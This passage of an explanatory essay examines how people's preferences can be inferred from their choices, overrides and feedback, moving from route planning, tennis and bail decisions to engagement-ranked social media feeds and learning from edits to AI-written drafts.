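We can also infer a belief from choices when we already know the preference. If the dispatcher's employer pays a bonus for every kilometre saved and nothing for easy parking, we might be confident that *w* is 0. The two inequalities then put *d* between 6 and 10, so we can use the same two mornings to estimate the dispatcher's belief about roadworks instead of a dislike of hard parking.

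Rawat and Rust point out that economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They call this a strong assumption. They cite a study of professional tennis as an exception, where it seems reasonable to take the objective for granted instead because players want to win.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) analysed where leading male players aimed their serves, to the receiver's left, right or body. It estimated how likely each kind of serve was to land in and to win the point, depending on the score and on where the previous serves had gone. If a player who mixes directions is choosing optimally, all three should give him the same chance of winning the game. The paper rejected this hypothesis for most of the pairs of players it examined.

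Next they looked for beliefs that would make the serves sensible. They fitted three models to ten pairings of server and receiver. The server thinks ahead to the end of the game in the first model, to the end of the point in the second, and only about the current serve in the third. In each model, the chances of success are what the server believes them to be, and those beliefs may be wrong. The end-of-point model fit best for four pairings, more than any other.

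Under the model that assumed the most foresight, players usually had to be implausibly pessimistic about their chances of winning. Andy Murray, for example, won 72% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, but his serves fit a plan for the whole game only if he believed his chance was about 58%.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the tennis players they studied lose points mainly because they misjudge which serves work, not because they act poorly on their beliefs. With correct beliefs and an optimal plan, Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%. This assumes that Djokovic would keep returning serve in the same way, but he would presumably adapt before long.

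All of this relies on winning being the only objective. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, makes the opposite assumption about a related decision, how much risk to take on a serve. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, while a safe one leads to longer rallies. Earlier work by Klaassen and Magnus had found that players don't balance this risk perfectly and treated the difference as inefficiency. Dupuy assumes that they balance it perfectly, but that they also enjoy winning rallies:

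what the player maximises = chance of winning the point + *δ* × chance of winning it in a rally.

The estimated *δ* was positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly positive for 76. If they cared only about winning, their chance of winning a point on serve would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by about $33,000.

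Whether a shortfall in winning counts as a mistake or a preference therefore depends on what we assume. Dupuy offers some evidence from outside the matches, including that players say they want to enjoy themselves and that top players spend about 90% of their training on rallies. Neither is very convincing. Players may, for example, practise rallies because that is where practice helps most. A better test might be to compare ordinary points with decisive ones. A player who serves safely for enjoyment should be more willing to give that up when a title depends on the point, whereas a player who has misjudged the risk would probably keep misjudging it.

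### Whose choices count as mistakes

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. If choices are the evidence of what is good for people, it isn't clear what to do when the choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an answer that doesn't require an underlying objective. They distinguish the options from the conditions in which a person chooses, such as the order of the routes on a screen. They call one option better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions.

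If the dispatcher picks whichever route is at the top of the screen, neither route ranks above the other under this rule. The rule is cautious, and with enough conflicting choices it might rank hardly anything. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let economists exclude suspect choices, and removing conflicts can only make the ranking more complete. The evidence for excluding a choice should come from outside the choices, for example from psychology or neuroscience, and should show that the person misperceived the options. We could exclude the dispatcher's choice on day 1 if we asked the dispatcher about the roadworks and the answer was wrong.

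Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that choices can reveal mistakes if we are willing to assume something about preferences. Suppose we let the dispatcher choose between €10 if the road is open and €10 if it is still closed. Somebody who only wants the money will bet on whichever seems more likely, so betting on "closed" when the road is open reveals a false belief. We can then work out what the person would have chosen with the right belief. We can't prove from the bet that €10 is worth the same in both cases. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a fairly modest one that few people would object to.

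Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden attacked the general project in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). In their view, many behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside an error-prone person and try to work out what this inner chooser wants. They object that psychology gives no reason to expect that removing a person's errors would leave a consistent set of preferences. Their example is a customer who takes cake or fruit depending on how a cafeteria displays them. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge and reasoning power, this customer might still feel more like eating cake when it is at the front, and it isn't clear what mistake that would be.

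The objection is much stronger for temptation than for false beliefs. A false belief about roadworks conflicts with a fact anyone can check, so we can call it a mistake without assuming an inner rational chooser, and the dispatcher would probably be glad to hear about it. Temptation is harder, because the driver who wanted the café and the driver who wanted the doughnut were equally well informed, and counting one of them as the real one takes a further judgement. The same question arises with people who regret how long they spend online.

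A habit may or may not reflect a preference. If the dispatcher learns that the road has reopened, tries route A for a week and is happy to keep using it, the old rule was presumably no longer serving any purpose. But the dispatcher might instead go back to route B after the week, saying only that it feels right. Even if we looked for an advantage of route B that the log leaves out and found none, that wouldn't show that the dispatcher was wrong to prefer it.

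## What past planning decisions contain: expertise, habit and bias

A dispatcher who goes back to route B because it feels right may or may not know something that isn't in the log. Researchers can sometimes test this with real professionals, for example by overruling some decisions at random and comparing the results. The oldest work of this kind, from the 1960s, argued for copying people's decisions without examining why they made them.

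### When a copy beats the original

Edward Bowman studied how factories set production and employment. The textbook method was to estimate every cost and compute the best plan. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), Bowman instead chose the general form of a decision rule and estimated its coefficients from managers' past decisions. For example, the rule might set next month's production at a share of forecast sales minus a share of the stock on hand, and a regression on past decisions would estimate both shares.

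This is behavioural cloning, but Bowman expected the copy to do better than the managers. He thought managers made good decisions on average but varied a lot, and that a rule would keep the average and drop the variation. In *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (1969), Howard Kunreuther tested this at an electronics firm. When the manager knew little about future sales, as in the first draft of a production plan, a rule based on the manager's average decisions did considerably better than the actual draft.

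Psychologists found the same thing with diagnoses. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' true diagnoses, and the equations were generally more accurate than the psychologists.

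Later research supports this. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled many studies of bootstrapping, which here means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. The models were more successful than the judges, especially when there was an objective outcome to check against. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer) applies the same idea to pricing in a sales office.

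Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built an automated model of each salesperson's pricing at an aluminium retailer, then showed the salespeople their own models' prices and let them adjust their quotes.

### Why it works, and what it leaves in

Psychologists explain these results with the lens model, which fits two linear equations to the same cues, such as test scores. One equation predicts the judgement and the other predicts the outcome. The judge's accuracy, measured as a correlation with the outcome, is

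accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

*R*ₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and *R*ₛ measures how closely the judge follows their own equation. *G* is the agreement between the two equations. *C* is positive if the judge tends to depart from their equation in the right direction, as someone with extra information would.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains that replacing the judge with the model amounts to setting *R*ₛ to 1. The second term then disappears, leaving an accuracy of *G* × *R*ₑ. If *G* is 0.8, *R*ₑ is 0.7 and *R*ₛ is 0.75, the model scores 0.56, while a judge whose departures from the model are pure noise scores 0.42. With these values, the judge overtakes the model only if *C* is above about 0.3, so copying works best when the judge knows little beyond what the cues contain.

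A successful copy doesn't show that the judge had the right weights. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that equations giving every cue equal weight also beat expert intuition. The experts' main contribution may have been knowing which cues to look at and whether more of each was good or bad. That knowledge is useful, but it is not nearly enough to work out how much parking would make up for an extra kilometre of distance.

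Averaging also does not remove an error that all the decisions share. Suppose our dispatcher allows an average of 8 extra kilometres for roadworks that have ended, and the allowance varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 6 km. The average squared error is 8² + 6² = 100. A rule that always allows 8 km has a squared error of 64, so it is more accurate than the dispatcher, but it still allows for roadworks that have ended. Following the rule also eliminates the occasional mornings when the dispatcher allowed nothing, took route A and might have noticed that the road was clear.

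### When people overrule the software

The changes people make to a program's advice are more direct evidence, because they show where a person disagrees with a stated objective. Karel van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied such changes at a supermarket chain in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, using data on 19,417 item-store combinations from five stores. Store managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. How much they moved depended on factors such as shelf space and the size of a case relative to daily demand.

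The pattern suggested that the managers were allowing for the work of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the software ignored. The researchers then built a method like Bowman's that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. In this case the managers' changes did contain expertise, and a term missing from the software's objective explained much of what looked like disobedience.

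Similar behaviour can instead come from bias. In another field experiment on store ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), managers delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The researchers were concerned that this reflected behavioural bias. Both groups of managers changed the timing of orders, so a program that learned only from the timing could not tell a sensible allowance for shelf work from a bias.

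Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with an American retailer of car parts whose software flagged underperforming products for removal from stores. The company's buyers overrode more than half of these recommendations. To measure the value of the overrides, the retailer followed them in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others for 12 months, across more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*.

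But George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market. Software has no sales history to learn from for these products, but buyers can ask the manufacturers, who already supply the same parts to dealerships for warranty repairs. Interviews confirmed that they often do. The overall loss arose because most products in the range were mature or declining, and buyers had no such advantage with those.

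The same buyers, making the same kind of change, added knowledge for some products and lost money on others. A program that learned a single general preference for keeping products on the shelf from their overrides would be wrong about both groups of products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar split in a large retailer's forecasts. Managers' changes helped when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

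Much of warehouse packers' deviation from software instructions had nothing to do with what anyone wanted. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied workers at Alibaba, whose software specifies a box for each order and how to pack it. Workers deviated for 5.8% of packages. In roughly three-quarters of the switches they took a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer, according to Imdahl's summary of the study.

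Sun and colleagues distinguish information deviations, where the worker has found a better solution, from complexity deviations, where the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. For example, software may correctly calculate that twelve objects fit into a box, but a worker may find them so hard to pack that he switches to a larger one. A program that treated every such switch as a preference would wrongly infer that workers like large boxes.

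The researchers instead trained a program to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new or old algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The company could use the workers' deviations without determining what the workers valued, because it already measured success by packing time.

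### The outcomes nobody sees

Profit and packing time are recorded whichever option people choose. In other kinds of work, the decision determines whether anyone finds out how good it was. The best-studied case is bail in New York City, where a judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. We can see whether a released defendant turns up in court, but not whether a detained defendant would have.

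Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict defendants' behaviour and compared its choices with the judges'. In one simulation, using the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detentions by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

One objection is that the algorithm learned from released defendants, and judges may have detained the others because of something they saw in the courtroom. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Another objection is that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence in particular or racial equity. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall along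 with racial disparities.

Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

| | Released | Missed court after release | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 10 |
| Strict judge | 60 | 9 | 40 |

If all of the lenient judge's 100 defendants were released, between 18 and 28 would miss court. The upper figure assumes that all ten detained defendants would miss it. The strict judge's 100 defendants are similar on average, so the same range applies to them. The strict judge released 60 people, nine of whom missed court, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 detained defendants would have missed it if released, or 22.5% to 47.5%. A program that learned only from this judge's releases would have predicted 15% for them.

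### Could any objective explain the decisions?

Kleinberg and colleagues pool the judges in their comparison, so they have to assume that the judges share an objective and have equally good private information. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that examines one judge at a time and makes neither assumption. It checks whether any objective from a broad class, combined with accurate beliefs and any private information, could have produced the judge's decisions.

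A judge who dislikes both missed court dates and needless detention should release people whose risk of missing court is below some threshold and detain those above it. The judge may know more than the record shows, but if their beliefs are accurate, the average risk must be below the threshold among the people they release and above it among the people they detain.

Now suppose the strict judge also sees a second group of defendants, with a longer history of missing court, and 55% of those the judge releases miss court again. The threshold must then be at least 55%. But at most 47.5% of the detained people in the first group would have missed court, so the threshold can't be above 47.5%, and no threshold satisfies both conditions. The judge could have detained some of the second group instead of some of the first and had fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail.

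The contradiction disappears if the judge may apply a different threshold to each group. For example, a judge who minds detaining young people more than older ones could reasonably accept a higher risk from the young. Rambachan therefore has to specify which characteristics may affect the objective directly, and compares only defendants who are alike in those. If every characteristic may affect it, the test can't find any mistakes as long as the data are consistent with judges having some useful private information. The test also can't find mistakes without a limit on how detained defendants might have behaved if released, since all of them might have missed court. This is the bail version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from their errors. The list of permitted characteristics is the extra assumption that helps separate them.

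For the 2022 draft of the article, Rambachan tested the 25 New York judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, 243,118 cases in all. These judges make a good test because the city's rules required them to consider only the risk of a missed court date. Rambachan sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and looked for contradictions between levels. The percentages below are corrected for running many tests at once.

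| Characteristics that may affect the judge's objective | Judges whose decisions no such objective explains |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

At least five of the 25 judges made systematic mistakes, even if we allow them to discriminate by race and age in any way. The last figure looks odd, because a more flexible objective should explain more decisions. The likely reason is that Rambachan grouped the cases differently for each test, which affects how easily the test can detect a mistake. For the same reason, a judge who passes may still be making mistakes.

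These judges' beliefs responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants, so their mistakes came mainly at the two ends of the risk scale. In Rambachan's simulations, letting an algorithm take over only the decisions where these mistakes occurred never did worse than the judges, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Letting it take over all of these judges' decisions could make that result up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to missed court dates relative to detention. This suggests the judges had useful knowledge about ordinary cases that an algorithm trained on the record would lack.

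Other mistakes are so common among judges that averaging their decisions doesn't remove them. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimate that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City comes from the release decisions rather than differences in risk. A model that copied the city's average judge would be more consistent than most judges but would still reproduce that gap.

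Judges' overrides of algorithms don't seem to contain much hidden expertise either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. I would still want to know what information the other 10% used.

### Learning costs and rules together

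Planners also follow rules of thumb, which a weighted sum of costs may represent badly. Holani and colleagues, whose August 2026 paper supplied the earlier example of a planner with a five-product limit, developed a way to learn costs and rules at the same time. The researcher lists candidate rules in if-then form, such as "if unit B runs in the first stage, use unit D or E in the second". The planner is then assumed to

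minimise *c* · *x* − Σᵣ *d*ᵣ*z*ᵣ.

Here *z*ᵣ is 1 if the plan commits to rule *r* and 0 if it doesn't, and *d*ᵣ is the reward for following the rule. Planners can break a rule when that saves more than the reward. Standard techniques turn each rule into inequalities. If *y* is 1 for each unit in use and 0 otherwise, the rule about unit B becomes *y*_B ≤ *y*_D + *y*_E, with a large constant that removes the restriction when *z*ᵣ is 0. The cutting-plane method that worked for costs alone can then learn both *c* and *d*.

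The first of three case studies used a simulated planner who assigned five workers to ten time periods. One worker disliked late shifts, and the planner accommodated this only when demand was low. The program allowed for such preferences, but it had no information about which workers had them or when the planner would stop accommodating them. It recovered the general pattern of both, but not the exact values.

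In the second case, the planner with the five-product limit had 15 products to allocate to three facilities and cared only about total return. The candidate rules covered every possible limit. With 500 past plans, the program gave total return a weight of 48.8 and the two irrelevant goals a weight of 1 each. It also gave large weights to the five-product rule at all three facilities. Its relative prediction error stayed below 0.005. The model that left out the rule had weighted all three goals equally.

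The third case used the Amazon routes, with candidate rules that rewarded drivers for staying within groups of zones with similar codes. A lower score again means a closer match to the driver's route.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.0632 |
| One level of zone grouping | 0.0593 |
| Two levels | 0.0573 |
| Three levels | 0.0576 |
| Learned costs between zones, no rules | 0.0571 |
| Two levels and learned costs | 0.0533 |

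Two rules did about as well as a separate learned cost for every pair of zones, and they are far easier to read. They also reproduced the shape of the routes better, with predicted routes moving between the larger groups of zones 96 to 99.6% as often as the drivers did, compared with 124 to 132% without the rules. The gain in accuracy is less impressive given that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues had already done about as well with learned costs alone, and much better with their tailored version.

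Holani and colleagues accurately describe *d* as the planner's tendency to use each rule, since a tendency may be a value or a habit. A planner might stop at five products because every changeover means hours of cleaning, or out of habit, because a machine scrapped years ago could handle only five. Both planners would produce the same plans and the same *d*. The size of the weight doesn't distinguish them either, because if the planner never makes a sixth product, the plans show only that the reward for stopping at five exceeds whatever a sixth would have earned.

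We could test whether a planner follows a rule out of habit by changing the reason for the rule. If new equipment cuts the cleaning to ten minutes, a planner who cared about cleaning should start making six or seven products, while a planner with a habit would carry on as before. Amazon could change the order of the zones in the suggested route for a random half of its drivers and see whether they still finish one group before starting the next.

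### When the log fills up with the software's own advice

Once a company uses an inferred objective to recommend plans, people's later choices are partly responses to those recommendations. If the company then retrains the software on the new choices, an old habit can become harder to detect and break.

Suppose our dispatcher faces many mornings like day 1, when route B is 6 km longer but has two fewer hard stops. On 55% of them, the dispatcher takes B out of habit. On the other 45%, the dispatcher compares the routes properly and takes B 40% of the time, so B appears in the log on 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 73% of mornings. With β at 0.5, a program infers a *w* of 4.0 from the full log and recommends B. If it used only the mornings when the dispatcher compared the routes, it would infer a *w* of 2.6, which makes A the better route.

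The software's recommendation now replaces the dispatcher's habit. If the dispatcher accepts it without thinking on 70% of mornings and compares the routes on the rest, the next log depends mostly on what the software recommended.

| Source of the log | Mornings on route B | Inferred *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 73% | 4.0 |
| Software recommends B | 82% | 4.5 |
| Software recommends A | 12% | 1.0 |
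| Dispatcher always compares the routes | 40% | 2.6 |

Retraining on the second row raises *w* and makes the software more confident in B. If the dispatcher comes to trust the software and accepts 90% of its recommendations without thinking, route B's share rises to 94% and the inferred *w* rises to 5.8. The company would see fewer and fewer overrides and might well conclude that the software had learned the dispatcher's preferences.

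Missing outcomes make this worse, because following a recommendation can prevent the observation that could have corrected it. If software removes a product from the shelf, there are no further sales to show that the decision was wrong. Similarly, when a judge detains a defendant on an algorithm's advice, no one can observe whether the defendant would have come to court.

Recording which route the software recommended each morning would help, but if it always recommends B, we still can't tell whether the dispatcher agrees with the advice or just follows it. To find out, the software could recommend each route on a random half of these mornings. The dispatcher would then take B on 82% of the mornings when the software recommends it and on 12% of the mornings when it recommends A. The difference of 70 points is how often the dispatcher accepts advice without thinking. On the remaining 30% of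 mornings, the dispatcher compares the routes. Choosing B on 12% of mornings against the advice means choosing it in 40% of these comparisons, which recovers the *w* of 2.6. This assumes that the dispatcher accepts both recommendations equally readily, and a dispatcher with a strong old habit might not.

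## Clicks, edits and ratings as evidence of preference

The dispatcher's software recommended one route each morning, and a social media feed works the same way for millions of people. It selects what each person sees, records what they do with it and uses the record to make the next selection. The users never state an objective. Unlike the planner at Dow, they also never see the objective that was inferred, so they can't point out that a weight is wrong.

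### From a log to a ranking

A typical ranking program predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, and sorts posts by

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action).

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the engagement that two platforms' programs predicted. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

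The probabilities are estimated from the log, but somebody at the company usually chooses how much weight each action gets. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.19 to A's 0.15. If a reply counts only 2, A ranks higher, with 0.12 to B's 0.10. Both rankings treat engagement as revealed preference, because they depend on the assumption that people who reply to a post want more posts like it.

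The log leaves out posts the user never saw. A user who would love posts about beekeeping but has never seen one leaves the same record as a user who finds bees dull.

Click rates also depend on how prominent a post was, not just on how attractive it is. Suppose that everybody looks at the top post and 40% look at the fifth. Of those who look, 10% click on the top post and 20% click on the fifth. Then 10% of all users click on the top post and only 8% click on the fifth, although the fifth is twice as attractive. Switching the positions of the two posts for some randomly chosen users would reveal this, just as random recommendations revealed how often the dispatcher followed advice without thinking.

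The data also omit users' reasons. A user may spend two minutes on a tweet because it is interesting, because it is infuriating or because something interrupted them.

### Two selves and one record

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away.

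In their model, a user sees one item after another and has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it wants another with probability *q*. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. Each item has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which makes the user move on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness.

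The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives

value of a session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

items seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

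Raising *p* therefore makes sessions longer and worse. The results below use *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, so the user wants five items.

| Moreishness *p* | Items seen | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would be worth −4, and the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the user stays away. If a platform increased *p* step by step, sessions would double in length and then the user would leave without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

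The platform can't recognise the problem from session length. If it had kept *p* at 0 and raised *q* to 0.9, the user would also have seen ten items, but the session would have been worth 10 instead of 0. Engagement can be misleading even when the user has no impulsive self. Suppose a platform replaces one short instructional video with a long series, so that *q* rises to 0.9 and *v* falls to 1.2. The user again watches ten items on average, but the value of the session drops from 5 to 2.

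Removing everything moreish would be a mistake too, because content that hooks people may also be better. If *v* is 2 + *p* in our example, the value of a session rises from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* increases to 0.55, then declines. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model also shows how a platform could reject an improvement. If, in the row where *p* is 0.8, the platform replaces every tenth item with a reminder to take a break, the average session shrinks from 9 items to 8.1 and its value rises from 1 to 1.9. This assumes that the reminder hooks nobody, has no value and leaves the user's interest unchanged. A platform that tested the reminder by comparing session lengths would count it as a failure.

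Kleinberg and colleagues propose surveying a small share of users after their sessions. If *p* is greater than *q*, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if *q* is greater, it eventually rises. The platform can therefore use a few thousand answers to learn whether to trust its billions of clicks. This assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, the kind of assumption Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected to. The model is also purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much actual browsing is impulsive and at odds with users' reflective preferences.

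### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared engagement to what users said about individual tweets. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. This chronological timeline reflects the user's choice of whom to follow. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

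The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance. The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, so 0.2 is a fairly small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
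| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked. Engagement and stated preference conflicted over political tweets, where the ranking picked much angrier ones and users said they wanted them less. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. We would expect those results if angry political tweets keep people reading once they start, but the audit didn't test why people engaged with them.

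The researchers then simulated a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty available. This timeline contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side; attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers apparently did not mind hostility towards the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility dropped sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. But this tie-breaking rule adds a goal the researchers chose to the ones users had stated.

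The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already selected half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each timeline was a snapshot from a single day.

### The trouble with asking

Stating a preference is also a form of behaviour, and people may answer as the person they would like to be. Someone who ticks "more like this" under a long article on pension reform may never finish reading such articles. The audit doesn't rule this out, because nobody checked whether participants would have been more satisfied a month later with the timeline they said they wanted. Earlier, we saw that people's reports of how they weigh the attributes of schools often predicted their choices poorly.

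Platforms also rarely observe stated preferences, and surveys produce far less data than clicks. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and answering questions about twenty tweets is tiring enough that Milli and colleagues had to include attention checks.

Researchers have therefore tried to use both kinds of evidence. Milli and others had earlier proposed counting passive engagement only as far as it predicts what users say they want. Agarwal and colleagues suggested looking at when users return to a platform rather than what they do there. This approach fits the two-selves model, in which only the reflective self decides to open the app, but it would be less convincing for someone who opens the app out of habit.

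### Edits to a draft

People leave a richer record when they use an AI assistant, because they reply to it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists several ways researchers have turned conversations into training signals, such as classifying users' messages, measuring the length of their replies and collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trains a reward model on them. The method has to account for refusals, since a user's annoyance that the assistant won't help with something dangerous doesn't show that the answer was bad.

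Many reactions are hard to interpret. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) points out that rephrasing a request or abandoning a session can mean different things. A user may leave because the answer was useless or because it solved the problem. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on the content of such feedback helped models with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

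An edit is more informative because the user shows what the text should have been. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) developed an early method for learning from edits in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. A language model writes a draft and the user corrects it. The model then writes a short description of a preference that would explain the corrections, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores it with the document. For the next document, the program looks up the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. Users can read and correct the descriptions, which they can't do with a score for each post.

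The method was judged by how much the user still had to edit. Over 200 documents, it reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The user in these tests was another language model, GPT-4, with a secret preference for each type of document. Learning one general preference for all summaries led to more editing than learning nothing, because the simulated user wanted encyclopedia articles summarized as bullet points and news articles as children's stories.

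Fewer edits didn't always mean a more accurate description of the user's preferences. For emails, the version of the program that needed the least editing gave a description that was closest to the right preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version did so 49% of the time but needed about 50% more editing.

A program can learn from a user's edit by imitating the final text, by treating the final text as preferred to the draft, or by treating the edit as a penalty that grows with the number of changes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to train on edits in all three ways, and notes that users may not be aware of their own preferences. All three assume that the program had enough information to write the better text itself.

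Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found that this assumption often fails in medicine. They examined 30,000 notes that an AI product drafted from clinicians' conversations with patients in more than 50 specialties. By their estimate, over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the program's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that had just arrived. A program that learns to reproduce such edits learns to make up test results. The mistake resembles the one about the dispatcher and the roadworks, except that here the person knew something the program didn't.

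Because the real notes are confidential, the researchers tested a remedy on hospital records with simulated edits. Training on all the edits brought summaries closer to what clinicians had written but added unsupported content. The researchers then removed edits that the input didn't support or that reflected one clinician's style. Training on the rest kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content.

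### Watching people use their devices

Other systems learn from everything a person does on a screen. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns screenshots and emails into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. In one example, it used two pieces of evidence, the user's habit of viewing ice cream recipes while writing and a message sent during a meeting, to infer that the recipes regularly distracted the user.

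Eighteen people let the system read their last 200 emails, then checked a sample of its statements about them and judged 76% of them accurate. When five people let it watch their screens for five days, the figure was 79%. In the email study, the statements with the highest confidence were all correct. But many statements were facts, such as where somebody worked, which are easier to get right than preferences. One participant's model wrongly listed an interest that came from a phishing email.

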